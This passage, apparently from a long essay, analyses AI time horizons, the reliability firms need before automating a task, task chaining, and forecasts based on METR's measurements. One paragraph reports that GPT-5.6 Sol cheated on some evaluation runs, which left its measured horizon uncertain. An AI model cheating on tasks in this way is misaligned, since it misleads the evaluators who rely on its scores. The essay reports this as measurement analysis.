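Finally, p is the success rate on the tasks the firm hands over. If staff can tell in advance which tasks the system reliably completes and hand over only those, p can be far higher than the average success rate on tasks of that length.

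### From the threshold to the curve

If checking the AI's work is reliable and takes between 10% and 50% of the work a human would need to do the task, automation becomes worthwhile at a success rate between 10% and 50%. Automation then depends on the middle of the success curve, so the 50% horizon is useful for forecasting it. When errors are expensive or hard to see, automation depends only on the part of the curve where success is nearly certain.

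A system with a 50% horizon of two hours and a log-logistic slope of 1 is worth using on tasks of up to 18 hours at the 10% success-rate threshold, 11 minutes at the 92% threshold and about a minute at the 99% threshold. This assumes that the cost of checking and the loss from a missed failure both grow in proportion to the length of the task.

In the office survey, by contrast, the curve is so flat that the leading models of summer 2025 would pass a 50% success threshold at every task length from five minutes to 24 hours, but would not pass a 92% threshold at any of them.

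The low end of the curve matters when nobody else can do the task, or when a success is worth far more than an attempt costs. There is no human cost to save, so the benefit depends on the value V of a success. With a reliable check, an attempt that costs a is worthwhile if the success rate p exceeds a/V. If an attempt costs $300 and a solution is worth $100,000, any success rate above 0.3% is enough. Across all attempts on the Erdős conjectures, GPT-6 Astra cost over $44,000 per settled conjecture, which is worthwhile only for someone who values a settled conjecture at more than that. When successes are this rare, wrongly accepted answers can outnumber them even if the check accepts only a small share of wrong answers.

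Shortening a task doesn't always make the threshold easier to meet, because the possible damage from a failure may stay the same. An email that takes two minutes to write can still lose a client. Suppose a person costs $50 an hour, the AI's attempt and the check cost a tenth as much as the human work, the check misses 20% of failures, and a missed failure costs $5,000 regardless of the task's length. The threshold is then 92% for a two-hour task and 99% for a 12-minute task, because the shorter task has less human work to save. The table shows the 50% horizon a system would need for each.

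| Slope (β) | 50% horizon needed for the two-hour task | 50% horizon needed for the 12-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 1 | 22 hours | 22 hours |
| 0.6 | 109 hours | 513 hours |

With a slope of 1, cutting the task to a tenth of its length cuts the failure rate about tenfold, but it also cuts the failure rate the firm can accept about tenfold, so the shorter task is just as hard to automate. With a shallower slope, the failure rate falls by less than that, so the shorter task is harder to automate. METR's slopes for recent models are mostly below 1, so if their curves keep the same form up to 99%, short tasks with expensive mistakes may be among the last that firms hand over. This is an extrapolation, since METR's data provide little evidence about success rates that high.

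### How reliable AI has to be in practice

Published estimates of how reliable AI must be to do real work are mostly judgements. Epoch AI says that real tasks often need a success rate of 95% or more, with self-driving cars as the classic example, but concedes that the right general figure is unclear. METR has said that some work needs 98% or more. Neither figure is based on observing what success rates firms accept.

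People already give AI work at success rates far below 95%, judging by Claude's own ratings in Anthropic's usage data. If 95% were a general requirement, most of this use would make no sense. A possible explanation, based on the formula, is that many of these users can spot a failure with little effort and lose little by it. But the data don't cover what users do after a failure or how many failures they miss, so we can't infer any user's threshold from them.

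Missing information is another obstacle to automation, besides unreliability. Epoch AI asks why people still write their own emails if AI can do hour-long tasks. To answer a message about a possible job, an AI system would have to know whether the recipient is interested and when they are free. To follow up on a project meeting, it would have to know what people said there. A success rate measured on tasks that come with all the necessary information overstates p for such emails, and a should include the cost of supplying that information.

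### When one weak part spoils the whole

Economists have long argued that the value of a job can depend on its worst-performed task. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. The idea goes back to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer and is known as the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The value of an O-ring job depends on the product of the qualities of its tasks, just as the success rate of a conjunctive task depends on the product of the success rates of its parts.

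The O-ring structure raises the threshold by raising L. Suppose one part has w = 100, a = 10 and u = 0.2, and a missed failure means people have to redo the whole product by hand. If the product has only this part, L is 100 and the threshold is 10%. With ten such parts, L is 1,000 and the threshold is 68%, and with a hundred parts the threshold is 96%. The threshold rises because more work depends on the part, even though the AI system, the part and the check stay the same.

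Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that people can use the time that automation frees. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines don't do. Suppose a job has two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it. Without AI, the worker splits the day evenly, and the job's quality is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend the whole day on the other and do it perfectly, so the job's quality equals the machine's. The machine therefore improves the job if its quality is above 0.25, even though the worker managed 0.5 on that task. So an AI system can be worth using for a task it does worse than a person, even in a job where qualities multiply.

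Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none at all, even if machines improve smoothly. Workers' income can rise under partial automation, because better work on the automated tasks makes the tasks still done by people more valuable. They conclude that when tasks depend on each other, common measures of a job's exposure to AI, which add up the risk task by task, overstate how many people will lose work.

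The weak-link argument is about quantities instead of quality. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy in which every task is essential and a lot of one can't make up for too little of another. In a simple version of their formula, total output is

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Yₙ)

where Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the outputs of the separate tasks. If there are ten tasks and each has an output of 10, Y is 1. Making the output of one task infinite raises Y by only 11%. Making nine infinite raises it tenfold, or a hundredfold if everyone who did those nine tasks moves to the last one. Only automating the last task removes the limit. Once AI does most tasks, further improvement at those tasks therefore adds little, and what counts is its success rate on the tasks people still do.

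Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US private businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms automated and when, a step they call heroic. In their simulations of the future, economic growth speeds up, but slowly, because the tasks people still do hold back the rest.

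Critics dispute the speed of automation more than the weak-link mechanism. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because it predicts earlier automation. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to how seriously each group takes weak links.

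Weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward some of the dangers. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that breaking a single link can do a lot of damage, for example if someone uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Because an attacker needs to break only one link, while a firm needs every link to hold, a success rate far too low for useful work could be enough to do harm.

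### Checking only the last step

If a person checks every step of a job, the checking may take as much work as AI saves. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study what happens when AI does several steps in a row and a person checks only the final output. For example, a data scientist might have AI fetch the data, analyse them and draft a report, and read only the report.

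For a single step, let t_M be the time a person needs, t_A the time it takes to instruct the AI system and check one attempt, and q its success rate. The worker repeats the attempt until it succeeds, which takes t_A/q on average, so AI pays if q > t_A/t_M. This is the same threshold as a/w in the case where the checker misses nothing, although here the worker retries instead of redoing the step by hand. For a chain, the worker pays only for checking the last step, but every step has to succeed, so the expected time is

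t_A of the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Their main example has three steps.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to instruct and check | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, the first two should go to a person and only the third to AI, for a total of 25 + 6 + 4/0.9 = 35.4. Giving all three to AI takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6. The chain succeeds only 26% of the time, but it avoids the 25 a person would need for the first step, and each attempt takes just 4 to check. AI therefore does the second step, even though a person would be the better choice for that step alone.

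This result depends on the check catching every error. If the check accepted 5% of wrong results, about 13% of the chain's accepted outputs would be wrong, compared with about 0.6% if AI did only the third step. The chain would then lose its advantage once a missed error cost more than about 180, which is less than five times the cost of doing all three steps by hand. A chain that usually fails is therefore worth using only where the check is reliable or missed errors cost little.

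The example also assumes that retries are independent. If the chain always fails on the same 74% of jobs, retrying is useless. The firm could try once and, if the chain fails, do all three steps by hand, which takes 33 on average. That is still less than 35.4, but most of the gain is lost.

The order of steps in a job matters because AI saves more time when it can do neighbouring steps together. Demirer and colleagues describe a job with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds of step alternate, using AI doesn't save time on any of them. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both in one chain and the total time falls from 28 to about 24.

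Chaining can also make adoption jump after a long period without change, even when success rates rise smoothly. In another of their examples, a firm has one easy step and one hard one, and the AI system gradually improves. At first the firm uses no AI, then it uses AI for the easy step alone. When the AI's chance of getting both steps right reaches a little under 40%, handing over both becomes worthwhile.

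Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chaining in two datasets. One contains O*NET occupations, with tasks that GPT-5-mini put into a plausible order. The other contains business processes whose steps practitioners documented in order. Human raters had judged that AI could substantially speed up 44% of the O*NET tasks, and records of Claude conversations indicated that people use AI for 13% of them. For the business processes, the researchers gave each step the labels of the most similar O*NET task.

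Tasks that people use AI for tend to be next to each other, but the runs are short. They average 1.45 tasks in O*NET and 1.16 in the business processes, which is longer than when the tasks are randomly shuffled. Among similar tasks in different occupations, AI use is about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely when people also use AI for an adjacent task. AI use two tasks away makes no clear difference.

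The model also predicts less AI use where the suitable steps are scattered. The business processes show this pattern, but in O*NET the effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Demirer and colleagues think the O*NET result may be weak because a language model had to guess the order of the tasks. They stress that all these results are associations and don't show that automating one step causes another to be automated. The data also contain no success rates, so we can't tell from them how reliable a chain has to be before a firm uses it.

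### Working around the unreliable part

The O-ring argument assumes the job is fixed, but a firm can change it. Suppose a job has nine parts on which AI succeeds 99.9% of the time and one on which it succeeds half the time. AI completes the whole job about half the time. If a person takes over the weak part and always gets it right, the success rate rises to about 99%. AI's success rate on the whole job therefore greatly understates how much of the job the firm can automate.

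This works only if the failures are concentrated in a few parts of the job. If AI succeeds at each of the ten parts 93.3% of the time, it also completes the whole job half the time, but giving one part to a person raises that to only 54%.

Firms can also limit the damage from mistakes. A shop might let an AI system approve refunds of up to $500 and send larger ones to an employee. With w = 100, a = 10 and u = 0.2, reducing the largest possible loss from 50,000 to 500 lowers the threshold from 99% to 50% or less, even if the AI system doesn't improve.

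Dividing a job takes extra work, though, because someone who takes over partway has to find out what has happened so far and why. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a professor who wipes the board because bringing in someone lower-paid mid-lecture would cost more than it saves. Work is easy to hand over when it has reached a self-contained stage, such as a finished design. AI could also make handovers easier, for example by summarizing earlier work. In their model, better AI can make jobs either broader or narrower, depending on how much easier it makes handovers and how much skill and time the remaining work requires.

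A firm can also keep a person on the task and use AI as an assistant. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives one threshold above which AI helps a person and another above which it is better to leave the person out. If the first threshold is lower than the second, working together beats either one alone only in the range between them. This range narrows as the AI system's information overlaps more with the person's. With moderate overlap, a weak assistant makes the person's decisions worse, because the harm from misusing its advice outweighs the little it adds.

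Reorganizing work can take far longer than developing the technology. AT&T took nearly a century to fully automate its telephone exchanges. But jobs can also change before AI replaces anyone. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) shows that firms may regroup tasks into different jobs even if AI only reduces how much context is lost when work changes hands. In his model, a bundle of tasks can protect an expert's job while the less expert job that included the automated task disappears.

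## From a success curve to a date

A firm that knows its reliability threshold for a task can use a success curve to estimate when AI will reach it. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Choose the task's length in human time, t, and the success rate it requires, p.
2. Use the success curve to find the 50% horizon, h, that a system needs in order to reach that success rate on tasks of that length.
3. Count the doublings from today's 50% horizon to h and multiply by the doubling time.

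The formula for the second step depends on the curve:

- constant hazard: h = t × ln 2 / ln(1/p)
- log-logistic: h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)
- Weibull: h = t × (ln 2 / ln(1/p))^(1/κ)

If today's 50% horizon is h₀ and the doubling time is D, the wait is

D × log₂(h / h₀)

Suppose a firm needs 90% success on eight-hour tasks, the best system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and horizons double every four months. The table uses values of β and κ within the range researchers have fitted to recent models.

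| Curve | 50% horizon needed | Doublings from 12 hours | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 53 hours | 2.1 | 9 months |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 125 hours | 3.4 | 14 months |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 185 hours | 3.9 | 16 months |

The choice of p can move the date even more than the choice of curve. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing AI with the success rate people achieve at each task length, instead of with a fixed rate. METR's contractors completed a little over 20% of 12-hour tasks. On the log-logistic curve in the table, a system would need a 50% horizon of about two hours to match them, but 68 hours to succeed on 80% of the same tasks. The difference is five doublings, or 20 months. But the contractors were new to each project, so a firm with experienced staff would probably expect more than 20%.

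### The wait from 50% to 99%

If a system now completes half of all tasks of length t, its 50% horizon h₀ equals t, and the task length cancels out of the formula. Going from 50% to 99% success therefore takes the same number of horizon doublings for ten-minute tasks as for ten-day tasks.

| Curve | Doublings to 80% | Doublings to 90% | Doublings to 99% | Doublings to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
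| Constant hazard | 1.6 | 2.7 | 6.1 | 9.4 |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 10.2 | 15.7 |

With a four-month doubling time, the wait for 99% success is about 24 months under a constant hazard, 33 under the log-logistic curve and 41 under the Weibull. With a seven-month doubling time, the waits are 43, 58 and 71 months.

The log-logistic and Weibull curves give almost the same wait for 80% reliability, but their waits for 99% differ by nearly two doublings, and METR has too few tasks to tell which curve is right at that level. Mahendrakar similarly argued in October 2026 that forecasts of high reliability depend on the chosen curve, while the trend in 50% horizons barely depends on it.

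METR's comparison of fitting methods supports this for the success rates METR can measure. For recent models, METR found that reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If horizons double every four months, the lower 50% horizon delays a forecast by up to two and a half months, and the higher 80% horizon brings it forward by up to four. The choice among the three curves in the table moves the forecast date for 99% success by 16 months.

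The doubling time changes only if a new method scales old and new models' horizons by different factors. If it left a two-year-old model's horizon unchanged and lowered the newest model's by 35%, a four-month doubling time would become four and a half months.

### If the curve changes shape

All these waits are for a success curve that moves toward longer tasks without changing shape. If β fell from 0.8 to 0.6 along the way, reaching 99% would take 11 doublings instead of 8.3, or 44 months instead of 33. If β rose to 1, it would take 27 months.

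METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at nearly the same pace. This extrapolates to a part of the curve that METR hasn't measured. A reliability ceiling would break the pattern. A system with a 99.5% ceiling would never reach 99.9%, no matter how often its 50% horizon doubled. Forecasting when systems will reach 99.9% would then require predicting when the ceiling will rise, and the trend in 50% horizons contains no information about that.

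### How fast the horizon doubles

METR's own estimates of the doubling time depend on the period and on the tasks.

| Models released | 170-task suite | 228-task suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is the same for both suites partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. In the second row, the doubling time fell by a fifth even though most of the models were the same. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the line between them became steeper.

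A few months' data can also suggest a different growth rate from a longer series. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. After METR released the larger suite, *METR Time Horizons* described the pace as tenfold growth per year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold annual growth means a doubling every 110 days, while a doubling time of 89 days would mean 17-fold annual growth.

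The latest figures come from METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has doubled a little over five times, or about once every four months, since February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes. The comparison is rough because METR used different tasks for the two models.

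A forecaster also has to decide whether the recent pace will last. In an investigation of Anthropic's internal research, METR found that the company's capability index, a score that combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

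Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the shortening in doubling times. If AI is the main cause, doubling times could keep getting shorter, but if spending is, they should lengthen when spending growth slows.

### The top of the task suite

The newest models matter most for a forecast, but their horizons are the least certain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The upper end is 3.7 doublings above the lower, or 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

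The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved many of the hardest tasks. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by METR's Ajeya Cotra. When a model fails so few long tasks, the data can set a lower bound on its horizon but barely constrain the upper bound. This problem grew with Claude Mythos Preview, and METR issued its warning about horizons above 16 hours when it added that model to its chart in May 2026.

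In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that Mythos Preview exhausted the suite only at the 50% level, with plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. He is right that a model can solve most of the tasks sometimes and still fail often. But the suite is too small to measure 95% success well, so a stricter standard would still require more tasks.

Cheating makes the longest horizons even harder to interpret. METR got three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a model passes 40% of its runs on 16-hour tasks honestly, fails 30% and cheats in 30%. Its success rate would be 40% if cheating counts as failure, about 57% if those runs are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

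| Treatment of cheating runs | Success on 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon if β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 10 hours |
| Leave them out | 57% | 23 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | 46 hours |

The highest horizon is more than two doublings above the lowest, or about nine months of progress. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, while excluding those runs overstates its ability if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

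### Several growth paths fit the same data

Even with perfect measurements of today's models, a forecaster would have to assume a path for future growth. Moss fitted four paths to METR's results on the 228 tasks. In one, ability rises in a straight line over time, which makes the horizon grow exponentially. In two others, ability rises at an increasing rate, so each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. In the fourth, ability levels off.

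All four paths fit the past about equally well, with Brier scores (the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes) of about 0.067. But the path that levels off almost never reaches a 50% horizon of one month, while the other three always reach it eventually.

A METR researcher replied that data going back to GPT-2 would probably rule out some of the paths. When Moss added the older models, the four paths still fitted about equally well, though none captured a visible bend in the trend. METR had earlier found that exponential growth fits the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth (hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date). METR didn't use a curve that levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and gives little indication of where it would level off.

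The next table shows how small changes in successive doubling times make the past a weak guide. The first doubling always takes four months. Depending on the scenario, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

| Doublings | Each 10% shorter | All equal | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 months | 20 months | 24 months |
| 10 | 26 months | 40 months | 64 months |
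| 16 | 33 months | 64 months | 144 months |

After five doublings, roughly the progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the models of late 2026, the three paths are only four months apart. That gap is about one doubling, and the uncertainty in a single model's horizon can be larger. After 16 doublings, the paths are years apart. On the first path, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

An AI system could have an infinite horizon even if its ability were finite. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* points out that people usually do better on a hard task if they spend more time on it, while AI systems level off once a task is beyond their horizon. If an AI system learned to benefit from extra time as much as people do, it could match them at every task length. This is an argument that the horizon's doubling time will get shorter at some point, but it doesn't show when that would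 start.

### Why the horizon might grow exponentially

Moss's fits describe growth but don't explain it. One proposed explanation, based on Ord's constant hazard, treats every task as a set of subtasks drawn at random from a large pool, with longer tasks containing more subtasks. The share of the pool that a system can't do is its error rate per subtask, so halving that share roughly doubles the 50% horizon, as in any conjunctive task. In this model, if the horizon grows exponentially, the share of unsolved subtasks must be shrinking exponentially.

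The proposal's tentative explanation for why the unsolved share would shrink in this way is that AI companies have trained their models on exponentially growing amounts of data, and that each tenfold increase in relevant data cuts the unsolved share by about the same factor. If so, the horizon's growth would depend on the growth of the data rather than on the passage of time.

For example, suppose relevant data grow tenfold a year while the horizon doubles every four months, which is eightfold growth a year. If data growth slowed to fourfold a year, the doubling time would lengthen to between six and seven months. If it slowed to 1.5-fold, the doubling time would be almost two years. These rates are the proposal's rough figures for how fast companies can expand the computing power for such training: tenfold a year now, fourfold after the present catch-up ends, and 1.5-fold once they depend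 on better hardware alone.

*METR Time Horizons* also predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which models learn from the results of their own attempts, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow as fast. The 3.6 months reported in November 2026 show no slowdown yet.

The explanation implies an exponential success curve, which fits METR's results worse than flatter curves do. It also doesn't explain why a model succeeds more often when it reasons for longer, since longer reasoning adds no training data.

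When GPT-5 repeatedly attempted tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. It must therefore be able to do some subtasks only sometimes, because if it always failed at the same ones, every run of a task would have the same result.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Some forecasts based on time horizons are now old enough to compare with results.

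In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to estimate when the 50% horizon would reach 167 hours, or one month of work. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) gives their range as late 2028 to early 2031. If the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours in mid-2027, more than a year before that range begins.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, projected faster progress. Its chart included a line with ever shorter doublings that put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out that August, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave its 80% horizon as 25 minutes, and a commenter called this strong evidence against the line. By the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached only 42 minutes. But Naam reads about four hours off METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview in early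 2026, so the line was only a few months too early. The scenario also had AI completing, by late 2026, tasks that take people months, well beyond a working week. The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts.

Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 was too cautious. When Claude Opus 4.5 held the record with a 50% horizon of about five hours, she expected a little under two doublings, to just under 20 hours. She raised this to a median of 24 hours because recent progress might be faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she concluded that AI agents were unlikely to still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. The horizon reported in November, a working week, is close to her original 80th percentile.

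Forecasts of full automation use much longer horizons. In the version of its forecast that Moss used, the AI Futures Project assumes that an automated coder, able to take over the programming at an AI company, needs a horizon of 125 years of human work. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 16 doublings from an 80% horizon of four hours. Counting from early 2026, the table of growth paths gives a date around the start of 2029 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, mid-2031 if every doubling takes four months, and 2038 if each takes 10% more time than the one before.

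Moss's own estimate, which gives equal weight to the two accelerating paths, was that AI would reach 80% success on a randomly chosen task in April 2031 and on a typical one in June 2030. Steady exponential growth would add about 1.7 years. His 80% horizon for random tasks is about six minutes for the leading models, far shorter than METR's, but this moved the date by less than a year because the horizon doubles so quickly on the accelerating paths.

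The required horizon of 125 years is a judgement that nobody can test before such a system exists. If one year were enough, the date would come seven doublings earlier, or 28 months if each doubling takes four months. The requirement is set so high partly because success on tidy test tasks overstates what a system can do in a real job. *AI 2027* recognized this gap from the start, as Naam acknowledges.

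### From test tasks to untidy work

A trend measured on one kind of task can be badly misleading about another. Epoch AI notes that if researchers had measured time horizons on chess, the programs of the early 1990s would already have had horizons of hours or days, even though they could do nothing but play chess.

METR's software tasks are much more varied than chess, but tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, bases part of his case on METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Lee adds that tasks at work often depend on other tasks and people, that goals change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the work was done well. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

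The automation of untidy work may only be delayed, but this requires AI time horizons for such work to double as fast as those for software. METR found exponential growth in horizons in other fields too, although the horizons differed greatly in length. At a four-month doubling time, the 40- to 100-fold gap between software and visual computer use amounts to a lag of 21 to 27 months. Epoch AI likewise puts more weight on METR's growth rate than on the length of the horizon.

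Naam's comparison with data from AI companies suggests that time horizons estimated from benchmarks may not carry over to real work. OpenAI and Google have published how often their models succeed at their own researchers' tasks. The 80% horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. Estimates that convert general benchmark scores into METR's time horizons were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

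Part of this gap comes from whose time is measured. METR's task lengths are for people new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four to explain. The gap in horizons also depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's 80% horizon, the success rate would be 20% if the slope β is 0.8, but 58% if β is 0.3. If success on real research tasks falls as gently as it did in the office survey, a large gap in horizons can correspond to a moderate gap in success rates.

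Naam's other finding, which is harder to answer, is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. If this continues, progress will fall further behind those predictions each month, rather than trailing them by a fixed delay. Four months is a short period, though, and researchers may give a better model harder tasks, which would hide some of its progress.

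Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to the vertical axis. Saying that AI improves exponentially requires a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as with degrees of temperature, and he argues that no such scale exists. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is an example, since each doubling in that range takes little extra ability.

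Forecasting a date doesn't strictly require such a scale, because a system crosses a threshold on the same day whatever units we use. But the choice of scale affects the extrapolation, because a trend that is straight on one scale can curve on another. The regular past doublings are a reason to extrapolate on METR's scale, but they don't guarantee that the trend stays straight at untested task lengths.

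If a system has never succeeded at a kind of task, we can't fit a success curve to its results, so there is no horizon to extrapolate and no starting point from which to count doublings. In its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has improved AI mainly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction.
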